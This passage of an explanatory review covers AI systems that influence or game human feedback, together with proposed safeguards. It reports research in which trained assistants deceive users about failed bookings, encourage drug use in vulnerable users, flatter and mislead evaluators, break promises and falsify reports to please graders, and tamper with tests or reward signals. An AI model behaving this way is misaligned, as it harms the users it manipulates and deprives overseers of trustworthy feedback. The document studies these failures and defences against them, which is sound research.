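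### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose values count. Several correspond roughly to existing methods.

| Objective | What it maximises | Why it is attractive | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, scored by the person's values at that step | The person living through a moment gets to judge it | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | All steps, scored by the person's values at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Converts Bob even with a horizon of one step, because his earlier self has no say |
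| Initial reward | All steps, scored by the person's values at the start | Gives no credit for winning the person over | Locks in old values, and pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural-shifts reward | Each step, scored by the values the person would have had by then without the system | Lets people grow as they otherwise would | Can't credit growth beyond that, and still pushes Derek |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the person's values to develop as they would have anyway | Rules out influence on values | May leave the system with almost nothing it can do |
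| Myopic reward | The next step only, scored by current values | The system can't plan to profit from a changed person | Serves clickbait, pushes Derek, and is less capable |
| Privileged reward | All steps, scored by one set of values that the designers choose | Works if they choose well | They may choose badly, and serving those values can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | No single score: every possible self must like the policy at least as much as inaction, and no other such policy may be better for one self and as good for the rest | Nobody the person might become is worse off than without the system | Often allows only inaction |

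RLHF for language models is close to final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it. They therefore score a flattering answer after it has flattered them. RLHF also resembles myopic reward, since the system usually optimises one answer at a time. The counterfactual learner from the diamond world is closest to natural-shifts reward.

If the designers don't choose in advance which self wins, only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave both Bob and Derek alone. But these two methods also leave Diana on the couch. It is hard to see how any general rule of this kind could do better, because a rule that lets some selves overrule others will sometimes favor the wrong ones, while requiring every self to agree gives the tired Diana a veto.

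This doesn't prove that no good objective exists. Carroll and colleagues examined eight objectives, using tiny examples in which they knew every reward function. "Doing nothing" is also hard to define for a system that people already rely on. They are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of which self to serve. They also note that their model can't directly express a person's wishes about how their own values should change. Those wishes might distinguish Diana's case from Bob's.

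### Are values discovered or formed?

The eight objectives and the plan to make learning uninfluenceable all depend on the assumption that each self has definite values, even if they differ from the next self's. Supporters of inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games usually assume that people have values before the system acts and that these values cause their behaviour.

Critics think this is wrong for the values that matter most in the long run. Hardly anyone has a settled view of what society should be like in a thousand years. People would have to form one by thinking, arguing and living through things, and a view they haven't formed yet can't cause what they do today. A system that assumes otherwise will find some pattern in their behaviour and mistake it for their values.

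A defender can answer that a person's values are already implicit in how they think, as the answer to a sum is implicit in the numbers. The defender can also ask why anyone would care about the result of a long process of reflection if they didn't already value it. But a person can care about thinking a question through fairly without having a particular answer in mind. The dispute seems most serious for large questions about the future. It seems less serious for whether a household is enjoying tonight's dinner, which is an ordinary fact that a system can try to find out.

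If critics are right about the larger questions, people have no existing answers for a system to discover. A system could predict what people would write after reflecting, but their answers might depend on what they read, whom they talked to and which questions came first, and someone would have to choose those conditions. If people trusted one such process enough to let it form their values, they could also use it to decide directly what the system should do, and inferring their values would add little.

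L. A. Paul argues that some experiences transform a person, and Richard Pettigrew proposes that people whose values will change should choose using a weighted average of the values of their past, present and expected future selves. Tomašev and colleagues use both ideas to argue against freezing people's values. The average is harder to apply when a system can decide which future selves there will be. If Bob's current self and the conspiracy theorist he could become had equal weight, showing him the content would score 0 per step and leaving him alone would score −45, so the system would convert him. The −45 includes the disappointment of a conspiracy theorist who will never exist if the system leaves Bob alone.

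### Constructive alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply directly to Carroll and colleagues. They agree that preferences change and that AI systems will affect them, and they object that a rule as cautious as ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They also reject the idea of a single set of preferences at any one time. People have passing wants, practical goals, commitments tied to their identity, and abstract values, which can all conflict. Since systems will inevitably influence these, Kanwal and Tran would have the system pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being within five limits:

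- **Inner coherence:** it shouldn't set a person's short-term wants against their deeper commitments.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should approve of what happened when looking back.
- **Bounded influence:** it shouldn't change their preferences too much or too fast.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it shouldn't add to the factual errors behind their preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure it is of what they want, the more it should keep their options open.

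For bounded influence, the system's policy $\pi$ has to stay close to a comparison policy $\pi_0$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B$$

The distance $d$ measures how far apart the person's expected preferences are under the two policies at time $t$, and $B$ is the total influence allowed. A second limit applies to each step. Kanwal and Tran do not specify $d$, $B$ or $\pi_0$. The comparison policy $\pi_0$ might be a system that does very little or, in education, a human tutor, and these choices would allow very different amounts of influence.

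The reflective endorsement limit doesn't protect Bob, because he approves of his conversion afterward. Bounded influence might, but Diana's change is just as large, so a limit tight enough to protect Bob would also stop her trainer. Epistemic integrity distinguishes the two cases, because conspiracy content gives Bob false beliefs and a nudge to exercise need not give Diana any. But it covers only factual errors, so it wouldn't stop a system from changing people's values with true statements. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a factual error.

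The formula for bounded influence also has a gap, because it compares averages. A system that pushed half its users towards one extreme and half towards the other could satisfy it, much as the chess agent could manipulate an unriggable process without shifting the average. Comparing the full distribution of outcomes would fix this. Kanwal and Tran call their formalism a starting point and haven't tested it on a working system.

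### Asking, explaining and manipulating

Any limit on influence needs a way to tell acceptable from unacceptable influence, and even asking a question can change what people want. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that more people favour a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, though the facts are the same. Making a choice can also lead people to like the chosen option more, especially if their preference was initially weak. If the dinner assistant asks whether the trouble with the curry is the heat or the price, a household that had never thought about the price may start to. This limits how well active feedback can measure preferences, because the people a system most needs to ask are often those whose preferences can still change when they answer.

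Explanation has a similar problem. Suppose the assistant truthfully tells the household how farmers raised the chicken, and the household then gives up meat. Its members understand more, but their values have also changed, and the assistant chose that fact over many others. One possible test is whether people can predict things better afterwards, which would detect a false explanation but not a one-sided selection of facts.

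*How much can value learning be disentangled* concludes that there is no boundary between manipulation and explanation. Extreme manipulation still differs from ordinary explanation, so designers can ban particular practices. The post adds that an AI whose values are closer to people's will have less need to manipulate them. This is a reasonable partial safeguard, but it can't settle which of a person's values the AI should be close to.

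*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, counts it as distortion when an AI moves a user's judgements of right, wrong or worth away from the user's "authentic values". It allows an AI to help users clarify their values through questions, or to offer several perspectives without telling them what to conclude. People can apply this standard to a transcript, but it assumes the user has authentic values to compare against. The thinking partner in *Deflecting the Value Compass* would probably count as acceptable support, but it still shifted people's priorities.

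*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* focuses instead on whether a change in values is legitimate, and argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. One proposed test is how much the person directs the change. This test gives a clear answer for Bob, who had no say, but not for Alice, who told her assistant to refuse her later requests and then, just as deliberately, told it to stop refusing. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* describes a continuing search for a definition of manipulation precise enough that an AI couldn't exploit it. It also raises the concern that goals which depend on human desires are a weak safeguard when the AI can manipulate those desires.

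A ban on influencing people would also rule out influence that many would welcome. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is Bob's case in reverse, and some of those people might have objected beforehand as strongly as he did.

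## What happens in experiments when feedback can be influenced?

A system can steer people's feedback only if that feedback can be influenced. Experiments suggest that it often can, even when nobody is trying to persuade anyone.

### How firmly people hold their judgements

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, gave 50 people an RLHF-style labelling task. For each of 20 prompts, they picked the better of two AI answers. After half of the picks, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected.

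People objected in 18 of the 200 cases (9%). Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap choice blindness. In an early experiment with photographs of faces, people noticed 13% of the swaps. One of Wu's participants had preferred an answer that explained Lucifer's title of "morning star" by linking it to the planet Venus. When the page then showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

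Some people who didn't object to a swap still hadn't adopted the new answer. In 42 cases, the reason they gave fitted the new answer. In 69, it fitted the answer they had originally picked, as if they remembered it without noticing the swap. In the other 71, the reason was too vague to tell. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people may have stayed quiet out of politeness or because they were in a hurry.

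The experiment shows that people are poor at checking their own labels afterwards and will give reasons for a preference they never expressed. It doesn't show that stored labels are wrong, because the swaps came after people had chosen, when a labelling platform would already have stored the original choice. Wu also cites an earlier experiment in which secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. An assistant that tells users what they preferred last time could have a similar effect, though people probably remember everyday choices, such as what they had for dinner, better than the paragraphs they compared in the experiment.

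AI judges have weaknesses of their own. Wu told 15 language models that they had picked an answer they had rejected, and nine almost never accepted this. But when Wu urged the models to reconsider a choice, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time. Some models also relied on rereading their earlier reasons to reject the false claim. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it in 1.5% of cases when it could still see its earlier reasons, and in 52% when its first reply had contained only the choice.

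Labellers' prior beliefs about a system can affect their labels. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to compare pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car. Each pair showed one faster and one more cautious drive, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing.

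People who had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious clips than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and the analysis covered 46 people per group and only the answers they felt extremely confident about. The study is decent evidence that opposite videos can lead people to give different labels. But neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, so it doesn't establish that either video alone changes labels.

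Such a shift can be reasonable, because someone who thinks a car drives badly has good reason to keep it away from cliffs. Dandekar and colleagues simulated this with an agent crossing a grid with cliffs. When the agent slipped (moved at random) half the time, it earned −7.4 on average with labels from a simulated person who knew this, and −8.5 with labels from one who thought it never slipped. When the agent never slipped, it earned 7.9 with labels from a person who knew this, and 3.5 with labels from one who thought it slipped half the time. But when the agent slipped 10% of the time, it did better with labels from someone who thought it never slipped than with labels from someone who knew the true rate.

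The worry is that a system that learns from people might also choose the demonstration videos they see. It could then make itself look more capable than it is, and people would label its riskier behaviour more favourably.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

A fixed dataset can't be influenced by the system that later learns from it, but it still reflects whatever influenced people when they gave their answers. If a labeller prefers the cautious clip because they saw a crash video, that preference stays in the data even after they forget the video.

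Wu measured how wrong labels affect reward models, using a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons between AI answers. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the comparisons, trained reward models on them, and tested the models on comparisons with no swaps. One measure was the margin, which is how much higher the reward model scores the preferred answer on average. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the margin for a model with 86 million parameters, while swapping 32.6% halved it for a model with 2 billion.

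The usual quality check is accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. Accuracy barely changed at first. The table gives the results for the smaller model and how often it disagreed with a reward model trained on the original labels.

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Comparisons where it picked a different answer from the original model |
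|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain why accuracy holds up. Suppose one answer is better by 1, so people prefer it 73% of the time. After random swaps in 16.3% of the labels, the record shows them preferring it

$$0.73 \times 0.837 + 0.27 \times 0.163 \approx 0.66$$

of the time. That corresponds to a difference in reward of about 0.64 instead of 1. The reward model is less sure which answer is better, but it still ranks them correctly. With enough data, this holds for any share of random swaps below half, so halving the margin sounds worse than it is.

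Wu also had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and judged the choices with the reward model trained on the original labels. With 50% of the labels swapped, the choices were no better than random, as expected, because those labels contain no information about which answer is better. But the faulty reward model's own scores still rose as it chose from more answers. The highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two even if the scores are meaningless, so a developer who watched only those scores would think the answers were steadily improving.

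Errors caused by influence are unlikely to be random, however. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of comparisons where the two answers were closest, the smaller reward model picked a different answer from the original in 40% of test comparisons, almost as bad as when half of all labels were swapped at random. Swapping the 30% with the clearest differences changed its pick in only 23%. People are plausibly also easiest to sway on close calls, though Wu's evidence for this comes from the AI judges, which accepted a false account of their choice more often when their preference was weak.

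Developers who use a fixed dataset can therefore tolerate quite a lot of careless labelling, but a bias that many labellers share is more dangerous. Collecting more labels in the same way would repeat the bias. The accuracy check might miss it, because the test labels normally come from the same people working under the same conditions. Wu found statistical tests that detect even 10% swaps, but they require either several trained models or a reference known to be clean.

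### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

In these studies, no system was trying to please the labellers. Feedback is gameable if a system can get better feedback by misleading or manipulating the person who gives it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chat assistant learns from gameable feedback. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate the replies.

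In each round, the assistant held many conversations. Williams and colleagues treated the best-rated ones as thumbs up and the worst-rated as thumbs down. They trained the assistant to give more replies like those in the best-rated conversations and fewer like those in the worst-rated, then started the next round with the updated assistant. The data were fixed within each round, but from the second round on they came from conversations the trained assistant had shaped, much like the dinner assistant that learns every January from the previous year's meals.

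The experiments used about 128,000 different openings, spread over four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: a user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the plan | Encourage it and leave out the dangers |
| Booking: a user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails where the user can't see it | A reply that doesn't mention the failure | Say the booking went through, or cast doubt on the trip |
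| Advice: a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The assistant's later replies, if the user went ahead and enjoyed it | Play down the risks so that the user goes ahead |
| Politics: a user's question gives away a political opinion | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Nobody told the assistant to deceive anyone, and it found these replies by trial and error. Williams and colleagues got similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

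The booking setting seems the most realistic because it doesn't need gullible users. Almost anyone who can't see that the tool failed will be pleased to hear that they have a ticket, at least until they discover that the booking doesn't exist.

### Singling out a few users

In those experiments, every simulated user gave gameable feedback. This is implausible in the therapy setting, where many people would rate honest advice higher. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. The gameable users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied that they made their own decisions and rewarded good advice.

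Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to treat the other 98% properly. To see why this increases approval, suppose the 2% reward only encouragement and everyone else rewards only good advice. Giving everyone good advice then pleases 98% of users, and encouraging everyone pleases 2%. An assistant that can tell the two groups apart can please all of them, but it gains the last two percentage points of approval only by harming the users who are easiest to harm.

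The result held when Williams and colleagues gave the assistant other cues instead of labelling those users as gullible. They point out that paid labellers are harder to target in this way, because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. But users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, and an assistant with a memory of past chats may have even more information about them.

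Williams and colleagues also let a trained AI therapy assistant write out private reasoning before it replied. In this reasoning, the assistant nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. They had not trained it on such reasoning, so the justifications were a side effect of training on ratings. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its replies, so it is poor evidence of intent.

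### Safeguards that made the harm harder to see

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the mix.

The researchers then used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from learning to claim that failed bookings had gone through, but the assistant instead learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. That may be worse, because users will eventually notice a missing ticket but may never learn that the tool failed if they have given up on the trip.

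The filter also let borderline conversations through. In the therapy and politics settings, it could recognise and remove most of the plainly harmful replies, but the assistant still learned to produce such replies after training only on milder ones that passed the filter.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. The trained assistants often scored about the same as the original model on public benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. When only 2% of therapy users were gameable, the scores matched the original model's. Safety training improved the scores without making the assistant much safer. Benchmark questions contain none of the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour, so there is little reason to expect them to elicit it. An AI judge caught the blatant cases when it read conversations like those used in training, which usually only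 the developer has.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. The results can't show what share of real people would thank a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, and the 2% isn't an estimate of that share. Williams and colleagues themselves call the advice setting unrealistic. The experiments do show that once some users give such feedback, a simple training method can find and exploit it.

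The experiments also provide little evidence about slow influence. Most conversations had one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and the assistant was not noticeably more harmful. They attribute this to the training method and expect longer planning to make manipulation more effective once the methods improve.

Users can manipulate a system through the ratings they give it. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users is enough to make a model spread false information.

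### A disputed experiment with real people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes it harder for real people to spot a model's mistakes. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story. Another model wrote computer programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

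The table compares the evaluators' judgements before and after the models went through RLHF. The last two columns cover questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and source of reward | Judgements that were wrong, before | Judgements that were wrong, after | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for this task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
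| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of the models' work 6 to 14 points more often after training, although the models had hardly improved. The story model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests evaluators thought of. The evaluators spent about as long on each judgement as before, so laziness doesn't explain the change.

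Later papers often cited this as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the code. During training, the software cut each story from about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models never received the stories. Under those conditions, a model can still learn to sound convincing even though it can hardly learn to answer correctly.

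Chandna and colleagues reran the set-up with the general reward model, using full stories, a newer language model and a prompt that told it to reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with about 50% throughout the original. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the evaluation with people.

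Carroll also co-led the study that used simulated users. The critique accepts that training on human approval can reward a model for misleading people, and disputes only what the experiment shows about ordinary training with paid labellers.

In a reply published in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues defend their set-up by arguing that many companies can't afford to train on long texts and that real judges often lack time to read a whole source. Both points are fair, but they support a narrower claim than their paper made. The story results show that a model trained to please a judge who can't check its work can also fool people who can check it only briefly, but not that RLHF has this effect when the model and the judge have the information they need.

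The programming result seems more reliable. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that hundreds of millions of people were using in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

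OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave a longer account. The facts it reports about the company's own decisions are well established, but its causal explanation is not.

OpenAI's update added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes to memory and fresher data. The model did well in the company's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its launch checks and released the update despite the testers' doubts.

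In OpenAI's early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may together have made the model sycophantic. The company believed that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had likely amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account includes a test that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. OpenAI did not go as far as saying that thumbs-up data caused the episode, although the experiments with simulated users make it plausible that the ratings contributed.

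Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky because he doubted that anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

The clearer mistake was in how OpenAI tested the update. It used users' approval both as a reward during training and as a reason to launch. If flattery raises approval, it improves both measures, so approval in testing can't reveal that training rewarded flattery. Experts who compared the model's behavior with what OpenAI intended did raise doubts, and the company later wrote that launching despite those doubts was wrong.

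### Learning to side with the grader

Much of the training of recent models relies on automated graders, such as a program that runs tests on a model's code. A model can't flatter such a program, but it can still learn to aim for whatever the grader rewards instead of what its users or developers want. Since these usually coincide, the model's behaviour during training looks the same whichever it aims for.

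In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model serves its users or its grader by changing what the model believed each of them preferred. They generated thousands of fake memos, articles and manuals describing a world in which, for instance, OpenAI's grader rewards one coding style and users prefer another. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. In both cases, a model that serves its users should write in the style users prefer, while a model that serves the grader should write in the style the grader rewards.

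Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been less reliable, because models may recognise such a prompt as a test. In one transcript, a model concluded that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run for capabilities only, with no safety training. In one task, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a certain editing tool, but the model then can't finish its coding task without that tool. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

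| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders want honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and OpenAI's leaders want the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the model's beliefs grew from 16 points to 78. The late version also broke its promise less often than the early one when it believed that honesty was to its advantage. A developer who tested the model only under that condition would conclude that training had made it more honest. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model was under pressure to falsify reports.

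The researchers also looked at harmless choices of coding style in 14 tests. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leaders and against an invented European law. Its choices between users, leaders and the law changed much less, which suggests that it wasn't just becoming more responsive to anything in the documents. But on two of the four main coding tests, the evidence that it increasingly sided with the grader was mixed.

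Models that have learned to cheat seem to be influenced more by their beliefs about the grader in general. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that passed coding tests by editing the test files. In a comparison of coding styles, beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's choices by 33 points on average and the cheating model's by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift grew from 2 points to 15.

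The trend in o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. The tested versions had no safety training and had been trained on documents written to change their beliefs, so the 87% is not a rate for the o3 that OpenAI released. Those documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please one particular party. The method correctly identified the models that favoured the grader or OpenAI's leaders. But on three of four tests, it found that a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this model had learned its role poorly.

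There is also evidence that models other than o3 track their graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In some of these episodes, neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Anthropic could also change Claude Fable 5's behaviour, and lower its reward in training, by altering the model's internal representation of the grader.

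None of these graders is a person, so the results don't show a model influencing anyone's judgement. They concern an earlier step, in which a model learns to distinguish the grader's approval from what people want. When the grader is a program that runs tests, the model has few ways to win approval besides passing the tests or tampering with them, but it has many more when the grader is a person who reads its explanations.

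## How can feedback be collected without rewarding influence?

Designers can weaken a system's incentive to influence people by changing when people give feedback, what they judge, or which consequences count towards the reward.

### Learning from records before meeting anyone

A system could learn as much as possible about human values from books, films and the internet before it starts to interact with people. These records are static feedback, so the system can't influence them. By the time it receives live feedback, it might know enough about harm to be careful.

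One difficulty is that the system starts without the values it is supposed to learn, and a capable one might act on a rough estimate before it has finished reading. A system can also know what people value without pursuing it, as with Gorman and Armstrong's video recommender. If the dinner assistant reads a thousand cookbooks but then earns a point for every accepted meal, it still gains by waiting until nine o'clock.

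### Freezing the reward model

In RLHF, developers usually keep the reward model fixed while they train the policy, so the new policy can't change anybody's judgement within one round of training. It can still exploit mistakes in the reward model, such as a high score for flattery. In the next round, people judge the new policy's answers, and any effect those answers have on their judgement becomes part of the data used to train the next reward model.

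Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show how a policy can take later rounds into account even when no single round rewards it for what happens in a later one. In one of their tests, an agent chooses at each step whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers its immediate reward by 0.5 and raises its reward on the next step by 1. An agent trained only on its immediate reward should therefore never cooperate. Cooperation stands for any action that gives up immediate reward to change the people or surroundings the agent will meet later.

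Ordinary short-sighted training passed this test. Krueger and colleagues then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, a method called population-based training. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although the reward was the same. A learner that had been cooperating was receiving the benefits when the program compared scores, so the program tended to copy it.

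Even without selection, three of five Q-learning agents kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that usually cooperates will usually have cooperated on the previous step too, so it credits its current choice with the benefits of the previous one.

The researchers also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article increased the user's interest in similar ones, and users who liked the top article came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. When recommenders were equally accurate, it caused extra change only at accuracies above about 60%. Because the simulation assumed that articles influence users, it shows that a training method can increase that influence, but not how easily real news changes people.

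The same could happen if developers tried out twenty dinner assistants for a year, each trained on frozen receipts, and kept those whose meals households accepted most often. This selection would favour an assistant whose salty meals had made its household easier to please.

Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that when a learner invested in one copy, the next learner there got the benefits. This brought cooperation close to the original level in most of the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

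### Asking about an action the system didn't take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes separating the action a system takes from the action a person judges. The system draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, the person rates the other, and the system learns only from that rating.

Suppose the household thinks that proposing dinner at seven deserves a 6 and waiting until nine deserves a 4, but the hunger caused by waiting adds 5 to any rating they give. If they rate what the assistant did, waiting gets 9 and beats proposing at seven, which gets 6. With decoupled approval, the assistant may wait until nine and then ask about proposing at seven. If it waits half the time, hunger adds an average of 2.5 to the ratings of both options, so seven o'clock gets 8.5 and nine gets 6.5, the same 2-point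 gap as without hunger.

The general result assumes that the rating the system receives has the form

$$\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$$

Here $\delta(s,k)$ is the person's real approval of action $k$ in situation $s$, and $c_{s'}$ is the distortion in the situation $s'$ that the system's other action produced. Because the system draws the two actions independently, the distortion favours no particular $k$ on average. Hunger might fit the assumption that the distortion is the same for every $k$, but a taste for salt doesn't, because it raises the ratings of salty meals only. The method therefore protects against the system making people more generous raters in general, but not against it changing what they like.

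Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a 3D game where an agent collects apples. The game stored feedback to the agent as the distance between two blocks that the agent could move. The ranges below cover two learning algorithms.

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
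| Approval of the action it took | 18–26% | 9.5–13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6–12% | 11.9–13.7 |
| Ordinary rewards, stored out of its reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the improvement came from approval alone, because these agents looked only one step ahead and had no reason to seek out the blocks. Decoupling then cut the tampering rate by more than half. The penalty failed even though the detector had caught every case of tampering by an earlier agent. The new agent learned to shift the blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

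A program supplied the approvals over roughly 100 million training steps. People could not answer nearly that many questions, and they may find it hard to judge an action whose results they never see.

### Judging behaviour that hasn't happened

People can also judge imagined behaviour before the system does anything real. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method for this called ReQueST. The system first learns to predict how its surroundings respond to actions. It then makes up clips of possible behaviour, and a person labels each moment as good, neutral or unsafe. It makes four kinds of clip:

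- clips on which its reward estimates disagree
- clips that it expects to score highly
- clips that it expects to score badly
- clips unlike any it has shown before

The high-scoring clips let the person catch a faulty reward model before anyone uses it.

In a navigation test, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. During training it started far from the trap, so methods that collected feedback only on the agent's real movements never learned about the trap. Their agents failed 75% of the time when later placed near it. ReQueST collected feedback on imagined visits to the trap and learned to recognise every unsafe position, and its agent never entered one.

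Simulated users gave the labels in those tests, and the system had learned about its surroundings by moving at random, which can itself be dangerous. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) instead had real people spend 160 hours safely exploring a 3D environment and 10 hours giving feedback on imagined behaviour. The resulting agent could do its task, and training it involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than training with a traditional method. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) also collects people's reasons for their preferences, and builds its model of the world from an existing dataset.

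ReQueST doesn't choose clips to elicit particular answers, so it gains nothing by influencing the person. The clips may still influence people by accident, as the driving videos did in the experiment by Dandekar and colleagues. The imagined worlds in these tests also contained no people whose tastes could change. To imagine a year of dinners, an assistant would need a good model of how the household's tastes respond to its cooking, which is among the hardest things to learn from old receipts.

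### Leaving out effects that pass through the person

If designers do have a causal model of the system's effects, they can use it to decide which effects earn reward. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) first name a "delicate state" that the system shouldn't use as a means to its goal, such as the household's tastes, and then compare each possible action with a default action. An action gets credit only for effects that reach the objective along permitted causal paths, and the model calculates everything else as if the system had taken the default action.

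Suppose a mild meal is worth 6 to the household and a salty one 5, but after ten salty meals the household comes to like salt, and each further salty meal is worth 9. Over 30 days, salty meals score 230 and mild ones 180, so an ordinary assistant serves salty meals. A path-specific assistant scores every meal by the tastes the household would have had under the default menu. Salty meals then score 150 and mild ones still score 180, so it serves mild meals.

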